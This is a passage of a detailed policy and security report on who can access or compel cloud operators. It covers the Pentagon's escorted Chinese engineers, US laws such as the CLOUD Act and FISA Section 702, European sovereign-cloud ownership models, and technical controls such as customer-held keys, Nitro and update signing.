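Cloud suppliers to the American government must hire an accredited outside company to assess their controls, and Microsoft chose Kratos. Microsoft said it had shown the escort process to Kratos but not directly to federal officials. A former Microsoft employee told ProPublica that the company was "paying for the outcome you want", which Kratos vehemently denied. Kratos said its job was to determine whether suppliers document their controls accurately, but would not say whether Microsoft had done so in this plan. An assessor with that job could confirm that every session had an escort without checking whether the escorts understood the commands.

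People inside the programme raised that question. Tom Schiller, a former Insight Global contractor, complained to a Defense Department hotline and to members of Congress in 2024. DISA's inspector general received the complaint, interviewed Schiller and three other people, decided the matter was for DISA's management, and closed the case in August 2024. DISA accepted Microsoft's plan the following year.

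### The Pentagon's new requirements

Within days of the first report, Microsoft announced that it had stopped using engineers in China on Defense Department systems. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, wrote that foreign engineers "from any country" should never maintain or access those systems. But in August 2025 the department told ProPublica that escorted foreign engineers with view-only access might still be an "acceptable risk" for infrastructure support, depending partly on their country of origin.

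The department's September 2025 requirements follow this more moderate line. As ProPublica reported, they allow only "personnel from non-adversarial countries" to work on the department's cloud. Escorts must be "technically qualified" in the code, system or technology they give access to. Providers must also keep logs that identify the escort and the escorted engineer, with their country of origin, and record the commands they ran and the settings they changed.

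The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets standards for federal agencies, had already recommended that escorts for on-site maintenance be "fully cleared" and "technically qualified". When Microsoft applied the idea to remote work, it took much more care over escorts' clearances than over their technical qualifications.

Logs that name both the escort and the foreign engineer are an improvement. The escort types the commands, so an ordinary log would presumably show only the escort's account. If the engineer worked with 12 escorts, that work would appear under 12 names, and an investigator would struggle to link the entries to one engineer.

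### Section 1692: citizenship or location

In December 2025 President Trump signed the defence policy act for fiscal 2026. Section 1692 puts a ban on access from adversary countries into law, but published summaries disagree about whom it covers. Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) describes a ban on people "physically located" in certain nations, and ProPublica likewise writes of anyone "based in" China and other adversarial countries. However, GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025), an analysis for government contractors, says the section bars citizens of those countries.

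An earlier draft may explain the difference. *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–8* (Stefanik, 2025) would have barred citizens of a "foreign country of concern" from operating or accessing the department's cloud, even under an American's supervision. GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the Draft FY 2026 NDAA* lists this text as section 1616 of the draft act, under a heading about people "who are not citizens of the United States or allied countries". The final section's heading refers only to "certain individuals". GovWin IQ's summary of the final act closely follows the draft's wording, so it may describe the older version. A location test therefore looks more likely, but a contractor should check the enacted wording before moving or dismissing anyone.

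The two tests give different results for the same team:

| Engineer | Ban based on citizenship | Ban based on location |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen in Shanghai | Applies | Applies |
| American citizen in Shanghai | Does not apply | Applies |
| Chinese citizen in Seattle with permanent residence | Applies | Does not apply |
| Indian citizen in Hyderabad | Does not apply | Does not apply |

The location test fits the risk of foreign compulsion better, because Chinese police can reach both engineers in Shanghai but not the one in Seattle. It also fits the department's older rule, which lets permanent residents handle sensitive data. Hegseth and Microsoft also used different tests. In his August announcement, which DefenseScoop quotes, Hegseth said the use of "Chinese nationals" was over, while Microsoft promised to stop using "China-based" teams.

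The summaries agree more closely about what the ban prohibits. ProPublica and GovWin IQ both say it covers indirect as well as direct access. Stefanik's draft defined indirect access as obtaining technical details about a system, including its configuration, performance metrics and access logs. If the enacted definition is similar, an engineer in China could not even read an error report and suggest a fix under the ban, so DISA's point that foreign experts only give advice would be no defence. A European rule this strict would prohibit the kind of consultation AWS plans for its European cloud, where specialists abroad may see system metrics.

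The ban protects against a Chinese order to an engineer in Shanghai, but Chinese intelligence could still recruit the engineer in Hyderabad, or a thief could steal her credentials. In either case the Pentagon would again depend on the escort's ability to recognise a harmful command.

### The investigations

The department completed a first review of contractors' use of foreign staff in August 2025. It told ProPublica that it had identified "a series of possible actions" but would not describe them. Later that month Hegseth announced a letter of concern to Microsoft, an outside audit of the escort programme, and a separate investigation into whether the engineers in China had harmed national security. ProPublica notes that a letter of concern is milder than a "cure notice", which can lead to the end of a contract.

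Hegseth wanted the investigation to establish whether the engineers had "put anything in the code that we didn't know about". That is the right question, but it is hard to answer because investigators would have to examine nearly a decade of commands, and some harmful changes look like ordinary mistakes. If they found nothing, that result would be only as convincing as the logs they had.

The department did not respond when ProPublica asked in December 2025 how the investigation and audit were going. The new act required the defence secretary to brief the congressional defence committees on the changes by 1 June 2026, and then annually for three years. The annual briefings must cover security incidents and how well the controls work. They could provide the first systematic evidence on escorted access, if the committees publish any of it.

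### Microsoft's version for Europe

In June 2025, a month before the escort story broke, Microsoft announced Data Guardian, a similar arrangement for its European customers. When an engineer outside Europe needs remote access, Microsoft employees who live in Europe approve the session and watch it in real time. Microsoft records the session in a ledger designed to reveal tampering.

In the European arrangement, the supervisors work for Microsoft itself, so they should find it easier to consult the company's specialists. But a European employee who watches someone else work may have only a moment to interrupt before a command runs, whereas an American escort has to paste in each command, which gives a competent one the chance to read it first. Microsoft's announcement specified where the European employees live, but not how well they must understand the systems they watch.

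Microsoft expanded its sovereign cloud services in October 2026. *Microsoft expands sovereign cloud offerings as data control concerns grow* (Singal, 2026) reports that customers can now keep their root encryption keys in hardware they own or with a trusted third party. A planned control panel will help them find gaps in their protection. Holding the keys gives a customer some control over its stored data that does not depend on a supervisor's alertness, but it does not help the supervisor judge whether an engineer's next command will damage a running service.

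### What makes an escort useful

An escort has to be able to recognise a harmful command, and ensuring this is expensive. Erickson told ProPublica that when an underlying cloud service breaks, only the people who work on it know how to fix it. An escort with the same knowledge could make the repair without the foreign engineer, and most of the savings that attracted Microsoft would disappear.

Checking a repair usually takes less knowledge than devising one. A good general systems engineer might not know why a service keeps crashing, but would probably ask why the fix creates a new user account. That engineer could still easily miss a slightly weakened security setting. A provider would therefore need some supervisors who know the specific service for its most sensitive systems, and could use general engineers for routine work. It could measure supervisors' competence by sending them test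 scripts with harmful lines hidden in them and counting how many they stop. A customer would learn much more from that count than from the number of supervisors with a clearance.

Even a competent escort cannot properly check 200 lines of code while a ministry's database is down and a senior engineer is waiting on the call. Providers can do some of the checking in advance by reviewing scripts for common repairs and allowing escorts to run only the approved versions. New scripts would still need a careful reading, which would make some repairs take longer.

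The escort must also be able to refuse. Microsoft's escorts had formal authority to end a session, but a contractor paid $18 an hour may hesitate to stop an urgent repair by one of the client's own engineers. The serving escort had raised the skills gap with Microsoft repeatedly over several years. Microsoft thanked the escort each time, but it is unclear whether it did anything more. An escort with that experience might reasonably expect little support for ending a session on suspicion alone. A provider could make refusal easier by keeping a second qualified engineer on call to settle doubts and by not penalising escorts for false alarms. When two people understand the action, escorted access comes close to dual authorisation.

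Finally, somebody outside the support team has to read the logs. Regularly checking a sample of sessions could reveal an escort who approves everything within seconds, an engineer whose repairs keep changing settings unrelated to the fault, or a hidden account that nobody has used yet. Logs are less useful against theft, because investigators cannot retrieve a copied file the way they can reverse a changed setting.

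## Who can compel the staff and the company

A qualified escort or a colleague who reads the logs can catch an engineer who acts alone. These checks help little when a government orders the provider itself to copy a customer's files, because the engineer who makes the copy is following the employer's instructions.

An engineer threatened by a foreign state may act in secret, against the employer's wishes. A government can compel a company only if the company's assets, licences or managers are within its reach. The company then tells an employee with access to do the work, and that employee may never learn who wanted the data. A rule that moves all operators to Munich puts them beyond the reach of the police in Seattle, but US authorities can still compel the parent company if it stays in Seattle.

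### The American test of control

American law matters in Europe because AWS, Microsoft and Google hold about 70% of the European cloud market. That figure comes from Philippe Latombe, who chaired a French parliamentary inquiry into digital dependence. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026) records the three companies' sworn testimony to the inquiry on 13 May 2026.

The CLOUD Act of 2018 amended an older law on stored communications. According to the Swiss federal administration's *Bericht zum US Cloud Act*, it covers data in a provider's "possession, custody, or control" and is meant for cases of serious crime. Investigators generally need a judge's warrant to obtain the content of files and emails, which requires good reason to believe that the data contain evidence of a crime.

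Legal scholars at the University of Cologne analysed the test for the German Interior Ministry in 2025. heise online's *US Authorities Have Far-Reaching Access to European Cloud Data* reports that their opinion became public through a freedom of information request. For a subsidiary, the key word in the test is "control", because a company can control a file that somebody else holds. Some American courts ask whether the company has a legal right to obtain the file, and others ask whether it could obtain the file in practice.

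The scholars quote a 1959 ruling about a New York bank, under which any officer or agent who can have a branch's records sent to head office "for any corporate purpose" has enough control to send them for a government's purpose too. The nationality of the clerk who fetches the records is irrelevant to this test.

A conflict with foreign law only sometimes helps a company resist an order to produce records. In 1968 the same bank argued that producing records from Germany would expose it to liability there. The court weighed each country's interests, the hardship for the bank, the bank's nationality and where the conduct would take place. It ordered the bank to produce the records, partly because the bank risked a civil claim in Germany but no criminal penalty. The CLOUD Act added a specific right to object, but only where the other country has an agreement with the United States. When the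 scholars wrote, Britain and Australia had signed one and the EU had not.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) gives American intelligence agencies a separate power to collect the data of foreigners outside the United States. Each year a special court approves the categories of intelligence the agencies may collect. Officials can then direct a provider to hand over a particular person's data without an individual warrant. The provider may challenge the directive, but the court sits in secret. The Cologne scholars found no right to object on the ground that compliance would break foreign law. They conclude that access to data on servers outside the United States again depends on whether the American company controls that data.

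The definition of a provider is broad. Datenschutzkonferenz (2022), the joint body of Germany's data protection authorities, warned that a company that counts as a provider because of a minor service may expose all its data. The definition also includes a provider's officers, employees and agents, so Section 702 distinguishes less clearly between an order to the company and an order to its staff. The section was due to expire on 20 April 2026, and Congress was still debating it in mid-May, according to Latombe, so the current text may differ from this description.

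A French Sénat report also lists Executive Order 12333 among the laws that let American authorities compel a provider, but the Cologne scholars read the order as authorising agencies to collect data abroad by exploiting weaknesses in communications networks, without placing duties on private companies. A customer needs good technical security against that kind of collection, and the nationality of the provider's staff makes little difference.

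### A warrant for a European subsidiary

Suppose an American company based in Seattle owns a German cloud subsidiary. Every operator is an EU citizen who lives in Germany, the servers are in Brandenburg, and nobody at the Seattle headquarters can log in. An FBI agent investigating a fraud wants a customer's emails.

The agent gets a warrant and serves it on the parent in Seattle. The German staff receive nothing. The parent's lawyers can argue that the parent has no access to the data, but the court will also ask whether it controls the subsidiary. The parent owns the shares and can replace the managing directors. In a GmbH, the usual form of German limited company, the owners can also give the directors binding instructions. The Cologne scholars expect American courts to find control in such a case and think the courts could order the parent to instruct the subsidiary.

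The German directors may break EU law if they hand over the data. Article 48 of the GDPR generally recognises a foreign court's order only if an international agreement supports it, and a company that makes an unlawful transfer risks a fine of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. If the directors refuse, the American court can fine the parent or begin criminal proceedings against it. The parent can then accept the penalty, ask the judge to narrow the warrant, or look for directors who will comply.

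European staff do not change the parent's legal duty, but they do affect how an order is carried out. In an ordinary global cloud, an engineer in Seattle could copy the emails the day the warrant arrived without anyone in Europe knowing. Here, somebody in Germany has to make the copy, and that person can call a lawyer, refuse, or tell a regulator. This gives the customer time and a chance that the order becomes known, though it would be unwise to count on an employee risking a job over one fraud suspect's emails.

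The directors' independence also has limits. AWS runs its European Sovereign Cloud through a German parent company with three subsidiaries, under two managing directors who are EU citizens living in the EU. One of them, Stefan Hoechbauer, is also AWS's vice president of sales for Germany and central Europe. He has duties to the German company under German law, but his career depends on Amazon.

### Microsoft's testimony to the French Senate

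On 10 June 2025, a French Senate inquiry into public procurement heard testimony from Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, and Pierre Lagarde, its technical director for the public sector. The Sénat's *Convocation* (2025) lists both men. heise online's *Not sovereign* reports that the questions concerned data Microsoft receives through UGAP, the purchasing body for schools and town halls.

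PPC Land reports that the senators asked Carniaux whether he could guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without France's explicit agreement. He replied that he "cannot guarantee" it, according to All About Industries' translation. ActuIA quotes Microsoft's representatives as saying that the company provides the data if compelled to.

The answer confirms a legal duty but does not show that Microsoft had ever handed over such data. A lawyer for any American provider, answering honestly, would have had to say much the same. Microsoft's answer would also have been the same if every one of its engineers with access had been French.

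In its final report, the inquiry called the decision to host France's national health data platform on Microsoft Azure "a clear error, if not a political mistake". The Sénat's *Urgent action required to avoid going off the rails* explains that a French alternative appeared to meet the security requirements, but had higher production costs and would have taken five to eight months longer to set up.

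### How well the providers' replies hold up

Providers reply that such orders are very rare. At the May 2026 hearing, Corine de Bilbao, president of Microsoft France, said Microsoft had never disclosed data from European public administrations. She said she knew of one case involving a private company in three years. Arnaud David of AWS said no request had led the company to give the American government data belonging to businesses or governments outside the United States.

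These claims rest partly on transparency reports, which the companies compile themselves. David said that AWS's statement covers secret requests too. Latombe doubted that a company could publish exact counts of secret orders. Frédéric Geraud de Lescazes of Google Cloud said American law prevents the company from discussing FISA requests in detail. Google publishes only broad ranges, such as 0 to 500, and its French staff know nothing more precise. A local executive can therefore testify honestly that he knows of no secret order while the parent company is carrying one out.

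The published figures are reasonable evidence that criminal warrants for European business data are rare, but much weaker evidence about intelligence requests. Jarnecki may well be right that people overstate the risk from the CLOUD Act, but that does not establish how often agencies use Section 702.

Providers also promise to challenge orders in court. De Bilbao said that Microsoft had won a case in an American federal court over a FISA order, but none of the companies gave the hearing a success rate. The Cologne scholars describe two other challenges. Microsoft refused to give the FBI emails that it stored in Ireland and won on appeal in 2016, but Congress passed the CLOUD Act before the Supreme Court could rule, and the case became moot. In 2022 a company that ran a cloud data centre challenged a Section 702 directive and also won, but Congress widened the definition of a provider in 2024.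 In both cases Congress removed the protection that customers had gained within about two years.

The reply that local directors must obey local law rests on statutes and company documents. No public case has tested what such directors do when the parent company insists otherwise, so there are no figures to support the reply. David said the question had never arisen at AWS.

Providers say they cannot hand over data they cannot read. AWS says its Nitro hardware prevents its operators from reaching customers' data, and Microsoft says its operators cannot reach data when the customer holds the keys. The Cologne scholars agree that a provider without the keys probably lacks "control", but warn that an American court might punish a company for making itself unable to preserve evidence. The French inquiry's report, *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d'enquête sur les dépendances structurelles*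 (Chatelain, 2026), concludes that the effectiveness of these technical barriers is unproven. If they do work, they protect customers from both a compelled company and a dishonest operator, so they are more useful than any promise about directors.

### Orders to stop a service

A government can also forbid a company from serving a particular person. The United States sanctioned Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court. Cyrielle Chatelain, the inquiry's rapporteur, said the powers it used were designed to fight terrorism. Google's representative confirmed to the Assemblée nationale that Guillou could not open a Gmail account, even for private use. De Bilbao said Microsoft had not cut off services to the court itself.

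Local staff are more useful against a shutdown than against a demand for data. AWS's European operators could keep their cloud running for a while with the emergency copy of the source code, and an American order could not easily remove an engineer from a building in Brandenburg. AWS also promises customers 12 months' notice before it ends any of that cloud's services, but such an order could override this contractual promise. Google has promised customers access to its code if it has to interrupt service, although its representative admitted that using the code would not be simple.

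De Bilbao called a general shutdown of European customers commercially "suicidal" for Microsoft. That is a good reason to think Microsoft wouldn't choose to do it, but it is less reassuring if Microsoft were forced to.

### Three ownership structures

A customer can reduce its exposure to orders served on an American parent by choosing a provider that has no American parent. Providers in Europe now offer three main arrangements:

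| | Foreign provider's local subsidiary | Local operator of foreign technology | Local provider with its own technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | AWS European Sovereign Cloud | S3NS, Bleu, Delos Cloud | OVHcloud, Cloud Temple |
| Who controls it | Amazon | Thales; Orange and Capgemini; SAP | Mainly European owners |
| Who employs the operators | German subsidiaries | The local operator | The provider |
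| Who directs them | German managers, whom Amazon can replace | Managers who answer to the European owner | The provider's own managers |
| American order for data | Parent may have to instruct the subsidiary | American supplier probably lacks control | No American parent to serve |
| American ban on software exports | Updates may stop | Updates may stop | Affects only components bought from American firms |

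S3NS runs Google's technology in France under the control of Thales, a defence company whose largest shareholder is the French state. Google has an observer's seat with no vote or veto. In December 2025, ANSSI certified S3NS under SecNumCloud for three years, without reservations. According to Google, the process took five years and covered about 30 services.

Bleu, which Orange and Capgemini created, does the same with Microsoft's technology. Microsoft says it has no shares in Bleu and no operational control over it, and that Bleu's services are physically separate from Microsoft's public cloud. Bleu had not yet obtained SecNumCloud certification in May 2026. The German software company SAP set up its subsidiary Delos Cloud to run Microsoft's services for the German public sector.

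If these descriptions are accurate, Google cannot instruct the operators, appoint their managers or log in, so an American court would find it difficult to say that Google controls data at S3NS. France's certification rules help to preserve this separation by limiting each non-European shareholder to 24% and all of them together to 39%. Google's representative said that Google could never qualify for certification itself because it is American.

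American authorities might still try to reach the European owners, since Thales, Capgemini and SAP all do a lot of business in the United States. The Cologne scholars find that an American subsidiary alone does not give American courts general jurisdiction over its European parent, although a branch might. Serving American customers can be enough to give those courts jurisdiction over a dispute about that business. The scholars cite a German software company that had to face an American lawsuit because it had accepted 156 American customers through its website. That reasoning would not obviously extend to a German ministry's data.

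Local providers can face orders from other countries too. In 2024 Canadian police obtained an order for customer data that OVHcloud, a French company with a Canadian subsidiary, held on servers in Europe and Australia. An Ontario judge upheld the order in 2025. A customer should therefore ask which countries its provider has offices and assets in, as well as where the provider's owners live.

Switching from a foreign company's subsidiary to a locally owned operator protects much more against a foreign order for data than replacing the subsidiary's resident staff with citizens. The locally owned operator still depends on foreign software, a weakness that needs technical remedies.

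### The powers of national oversight

A state can counter a foreign order by making it costly for the company to comply. To do so credibly, it needs to know who operates the cloud and what they did, and it needs a penalty the company would notice. The main powers sit with different authorities:

| Power | France | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve staff | The responsible ministry, after security service checks, for classified work | The economics ministry for company staff, after checks by domestic intelligence | DCSA, for most clearances |
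| Inspect | ANSSI for certified clouds; CNIL, the privacy regulator, for personal data | BSI for cybersecurity; data protection commissioners | DCSA for cleared contractors; DISA for the Pentagon's cloud |
| See logs | ANSSI and CNIL, during their checks | BSI and data protection commissioners, during theirs | The customer agency, mainly through its contract |
| Audit | Assessors approved by ANSSI | Private auditors, using BSI's cloud criteria | Accredited assessors, under the federal cloud programme FedRAMP |
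| Punish | ANSSI can withdraw certification; CNIL can fine | BSI and data protection commissioners can fine | Agencies can end contracts; the foreign investment committee CFIUS can fine |

There is little published evidence that authorities use these powers against cloud operators. The clearest French example is ANSSI's long examination of S3NS, but the assessors' findings are confidential. ANSSI also has read-only access to some of Microsoft's source code, by agreement with the company. CNIL was willing to fine Microsoft €60 million in 2022, but that case concerned advertising cookies on Bing, not operators' access.

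ANSSI has a separate standard for companies that administer and maintain other organisations' systems. Cloud Temple told the Assemblée nationale inquiry that it was completing certification under this standard, which covers uses that SecNumCloud does not. The standard comes closer than a general cloud certificate to supervising operators, but it still certifies the company, and the employer chooses the individuals.

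Germany's BSI has a cooperation agreement with AWS, but the agreement does not show that BSI has inspected anyone's work. German authorities have limited power over providers based elsewhere in the EU, because European cybersecurity and privacy law gives the leading role to the country where a company has its main EU establishment. For several large American companies that country is Ireland, which Chatelain accuses of obstructing enforcement of the GDPR.

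The best published example of a penalty is the $60 million fine against T-Mobile US that CFIUS announced in 2024. The company had failed to prevent unauthorised access to sensitive data and to report some of that access promptly, which it blamed on technical problems after its merger with Sprint. T-Mobile, whose main owner is Deutsche Telekom, had signed a security agreement with the American government as a condition of the merger. American authorities had the same worry about a German parent company that Europeans have about American ones, and they addressed it with an agreement they could enforce.

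The United States can go further for classified work. Under a proxy agreement, a foreign owner transfers its voting rights to government-approved American citizens with security clearances, and keeps little say beyond major decisions such as selling the company. AWS's European advisory board has no comparable power. A European government that wanted a foreign provider's subsidiary to be truly independent could ask for a similar arrangement.

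An authority can have these powers and still use them poorly, as the Pentagon's long failure to notice Microsoft's Chinese engineers showed. An authority that relies on yearly audits is also unlikely to detect that a company has copied data under a foreign warrant. The copy may look like an ordinary backup in the logs, and the employees who made it may be under orders to say nothing. The authority would have a better chance if it received the logs directly and could question operators in private.

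### When the host state applies the pressure

Local police have authority over local staff. This is part of the appeal for customers who trust their own government, but it can be the main danger for customers who don't.

In September 2021 Russia wanted Apple and Google to remove an app in which supporters of the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny recommended candidates for the parliamentary election. The Washington Post later reported that agents went to the home of Google's top executive in Moscow and gave her 24 hours to have the app removed or go to prison. Google moved her to a hotel under an assumed name, and the agents found her there. Apple's main representative in Moscow had a similar experience. Both companies removed the app within hours.

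Russia threatened the two employees in Moscow to change a decision by companies in California. The threats did not depend on the employees having technical access to the app stores. A company with no staff in the country would have been much harder to pressure. Russia seems to have understood this, because it passed a law that year requiring large foreign internet companies to open local offices.

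China uses a structure that resembles Bleu. Since 2014 the Chinese company 21Vianet has operated Microsoft's cloud in China separately from the global one, using technology licensed from Microsoft. Chinese law restricts foreign ownership of such services. A Chinese ministry gains strong protection against American orders, since Microsoft does not run the machines. A foreign company or a Chinese human rights lawyer who uses the same cloud benefits much less. 21Vianet's operators would find it as hard to refuse the security forces as Microsoft's own engineers in China would, and they have no foreign employer to refer a request to. This does not prove that the authorities have taken any particular customer's data.

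Democratic governments also make demands on local companies, under better legal safeguards. Google told the French inquiry that it receives nearly 15,000 official requests a year in France and answers 80% of them. Many probably concern ordinary email accounts, so the number is not comparable with Microsoft's single business case. Still, it suggests that a user in France is far more likely to lose privacy to a French investigator than to an American one. Since August 2026, the EU's e-evidence regulation has also allowed an authority in one member state to order a provider in another to produce data, wherever the provider stores them.

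War can make local staff a risk even for a government that trusts them completely. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, AWS helped move more than ten petabytes of data from 42 Ukrainian authorities out of reach of the attacks. If Ukraine had strictly required that only staff inside the country operate its government cloud, those operators, and perhaps the government's records, would have been within reach of the invading army. Jarnecki describes Estonia's "data embassy", which keeps state data abroad in case of occupation.

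### Which owners gain from local staff

A European ministry that worries about China or Russia gains the most from local staff. If everyone who operates its cloud lives and works in the EU, foreign police cannot arrest them at home but may still be able to threaten their relatives abroad. The ministry has this protection even if its provider is American-owned.

The same ministry gains less from local staff if it is worried about the United States. European staff at an American subsidiary can delay an order and may expose it, and they can keep a service running for some time after a shutdown. The ministry needs a locally owned operator, or encryption that the provider cannot undo, to take the data out of the parent company's control. It should pay for local ownership before a stricter citizenship rule.

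A newspaper that investigates its own government, or a foreign company in a country with weak courts, may be safer with operators in another country, because a local staff rule strengthens the party they have most reason to fear.

Criminal warrants are better suited to obtaining a suspect's emails than to obtaining model weights, which are rarely evidence of a crime. A government that wants to control an AI model is more likely to use export controls, sanctions or secret intelligence powers. Local staff gave Anthropic no protection in June 2026, because its own government issued the order and the company had to obey it.

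An American developer that rents a data centre abroad also has to consider the host government. Local technicians can be vetted, competent and loyal to their employer, and still have no safe way to refuse their own security service. The developer would do better to let only staff at home copy the weights, and to give local staff only the access they need to repair the machines. A European developer using an American-owned cloud has to consider that the American government may order the parent company to hand over the weights. European operators help against such an order only as long as the parent company cannot reach the weights without them.

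## Limiting what any operator or software update can do

How a parent company has built its cloud largely determines whether it can reach a customer's files without involving its local staff. A provider can restrict what its engineers can do, whatever their citizenship, by limiting how long their access lasts, requiring other people to approve it or removing it altogether. It still has to control what arrives in software updates.

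### Temporary access and second approvers

Microsoft gives its engineers access to customer data only while a task requires it. An engineer who holds elevated rights for two hours a week has them about 1% of the time. A thief who steals her password can usually reach very little without filing a request for more access. The limit is less effective against a malicious engineer, who can wait for a genuine fault and misuse the access she is given to fix it.

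Fewer sessions also mean fewer chances for misuse. Engineers resolve most support cases without directly accessing the customer's resources, according to Microsoft's *Transparency logs (preview)*. S3NS, which runs Google's technology in France, also restricts which machines its administrators use. Ruget's *Security architecture and inspectability at s3ns.io* describes dedicated terminals that must prove their software is unaltered when they connect to live systems. A stolen password should be of little use without one of these terminals.

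A second approver makes it harder for a dishonest engineer to act alone. When the customer approves access, as with Microsoft's Customer Lockbox, the approver is independent of the provider. But Lockbox does not apply to legal demands or major emergencies, and the customer's approver, such as a hospital's IT manager, may not understand the request.

AWS applies a version of dual authorisation to the software of Nitro, the system that runs its servers. At least one colleague and one long-serving engineer review every change, according to AWS's *Change management for the Nitro System*. Review by two employees is still a poor defence against an order to their company, since both answer to head office.

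Microsoft may have found a partial remedy. It originally planned for its own European employees to supervise foreign engineers under Data Guardian. *Microsoft adds EU access oversight and offline AI to its sovereign cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a "trusted European partner" will oversee the logins instead. The partner's staff could probably refuse more easily than Microsoft's, but they may be reluctant to if the partner depends on Microsoft for business. It is unclear whether the partner can block a session or only watch it.

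### Keys that the customer holds

Suppose the German health agency keeps a root encryption key in a device in its own building. The cloud stores the encrypted patient records and an encrypted copy of the working key that unlocks them. When the database starts, it sends the encrypted working key to the agency's device, which decrypts it and sends it back. If the agency disconnects the device, nobody can unlock the stored records again.

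An American order for a copy of the stored files would then produce only unreadable data. The protection is weaker while the database is running, because the database needs the working key and some records in readable form, and a provider could in principle capture them.

The agency also takes on new risks. It loses its records if it loses the root key, and its database may not start if the device is offline. It could pay another company to look after the key, but that company can receive legal orders too.

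Like Microsoft, AWS lets its European customers keep their keys in external stores. Germany's BSI included external keys, or an equivalent, in the cloud autonomy criteria it published in April 2026. arc42's *C3A* explains that the criteria are not binding in themselves. Customers choose the ones that suit their risks.

### Machines without an operator login

AWS has gone further with Nitro, which combines custom hardware with a very small hypervisor, the program that divides a server among customers. AWS states that nobody can log in to a Nitro server or read the memory of a customer's virtual machine. Operators who maintain the server can send it only a limited set of commands, none of which gives access to customer data.

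The security company NCC Group reviewed these claims for AWS and found no gaps in the design (Redford and Kuan, 2023, *Bewertung der Sicherheitsaussagen bezüglich der AWS Nitro System APIs*). An operator's permission covers only specified machines and expires after a short time, and quotas cap how many machines one person can affect. The reviewers liken the damage a malicious operator could do to that from a minor hardware failure. If they are right, the quotas matter as much as the lack of a login, because they limit what an angry administrator could destroy.

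The review is weaker evidence than AWS's publicity suggests. Redford and Kuan relied mostly on interviews with AWS engineers and AWS documents. They did no testing and could not guarantee that AWS had built what it described. They also did not cover the hypervisor's code, the firmware (the software built into the hardware) or physical attacks.

AWS has since produced better evidence for the Nitro Isolation Engine, the component that keeps customers' virtual machines apart. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) describes a machine-checked proof of 330,000 lines for it. The proof rules out whole classes of programming error in that component, which interviews cannot do, but it does not cover the rest of the cloud.

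The claim about logins also covers only the rented machine. AWS runs many services on top of it, and each needs its own assessment. NCC Group has reviewed operator access to one of them, Elastic Kubernetes Service, according to CCS Insight's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud Launch*.

Removing the login makes some repairs harder. AWS's engineers cannot investigate certain rare faults on the affected server, so they have to reproduce them on separate hardware with the customer's help.

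### Confidential computing and physical access

Ordinary encryption protects data on disks and networks. Confidential computing uses hardware to keep data encrypted or isolated while in use, so that the machine's operator cannot read it.

Before the customer sends anything secret, it needs proof that the right software is running. The hardware calculates a short fingerprint of the software as it starts and signs it. The customer's key service compares this fingerprint with an approved one and releases the decryption key only if they match. Wilson presents this technique, called attestation, as a way to run AI models without exposing their weights to operators.

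The customer still has to trust whoever made the hardware. AWS both designs the Nitro hardware and vouches for the fingerprint. The fingerprint therefore protects well against one dishonest AWS engineer, but much less well against AWS acting under an order. A customer can choose machines that rely on another company's security chip, but the main suppliers of those chips are American too.

Researchers with physical access to a machine have also defeated confidential computing in published work. Chipmakers have generally not promised that the technology will stop such attacks. A data centre technician can read almost nothing from an encrypted disk, but a skilled one with time alone beside a server may be a serious risk. Technicians still need vetting and supervision if the machines process data that a foreign state would want.

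Staff must pass two-factor authentication at least twice to reach the machines in AWS data centres, and authorised employees escort every visitor, according to AWS's *Nitro System security in context*. These rules keep strangers out, but they would not stop a recruited technician who has a legitimate reason to be there.

The table shows how each control applies to the five routes to harm: pressure on a person, an order to the company, an insider's own motives, recruitment or planting of an insider, and stolen credentials or software flaws.

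| Control | Routes it can block | Whom the customer still trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary access | Stolen credentials; shortens the opportunity for any insider | The operator during a session, and whoever approves it |
| Customer approval | Any one operator acting alone; stolen credentials | The customer's own approver, and the provider, which decides when to ask |
| Dual authorisation | Any one operator acting alone; stolen credentials | The second approver, and the employer if both work for it |
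| Customer-held keys | All five, for stored data | The software that handles decrypted data, and the keepers of the root key |
| No operator login | Any operator reading data, willingly or under threat; stolen operator credentials | Developers, the people who release updates, and technicians |
| Confidential computing | All five, for data in use, if the hardware holds | The hardware's maker, the approved software, and anyone who can touch the machine |

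Keys and confidential computing protect secrets but do not keep a service running, so an operator who cannot read a database may still be able to switch it off.

### Updates as access without a login

An engineer in Seattle who cannot log in to a server in Brandenburg may still write the software that runs on it. Once local staff install her update, her code has all the rights of the program it replaces. If the hypervisor can access a customer's memory, so can a new version of it. An update could also add a login to a system that had none.

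AWS can replace critical Nitro firmware while the machine is running, with "nearly imperceptible impact" on customers' work, according to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*. This lets AWS fix security holes with little disruption, but it also means customers may not notice a harmful update.

AWS has strong protection against one rogue developer. After the reviews, an automated system builds and tests the software and signs it with a key that only this system can use. AWS then installs the update in stages and automatically reverses it if something goes wrong. A signature proves that the update came through AWS's process, but not that it is harmless. If a government compelled AWS to write a special version, AWS could have its reviewers approve that version and its system sign it.

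Such an order would be much more conspicuous than a demand for a file, because many more people would have to take part. In 2016 an American court ordered Apple to write software to help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple objected publicly, and the government dropped the case after finding another way in, so higher courts never ruled on whether Apple could be forced to write the software.

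Refusing updates is not safe either. Attackers often learn about a flaw when the supplier publishes the fix, so a cloud that stops updating becomes easier for outsiders to break into.

### How local operators receive and check updates

AWS's overview of its European cloud does not explain whether local staff inspect the updates that global teams write or only decide when to install them. Local staff probably do not compare every update with the emergency copy of the source code, because Amazon reserves that copy for exceptional cases. InfoQ quotes Hacker News commenters who say the Nitro hypervisor team is in Berlin, which would help a little, but AWS describes Nitro's developers as "globally distributed". InfoQ also asks whether anyone has audited the rest of AWS's software for back doors.

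S3NS says it diverts each Google update to a quarantine cloud that holds no customer data. Automated tools take apart each program, check it against security criteria and compare its behaviour with the previous version's. S3NS then decides whether to install the update. Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification* adds that S3NS can read Google's source code, which helps it audit the software in depth.

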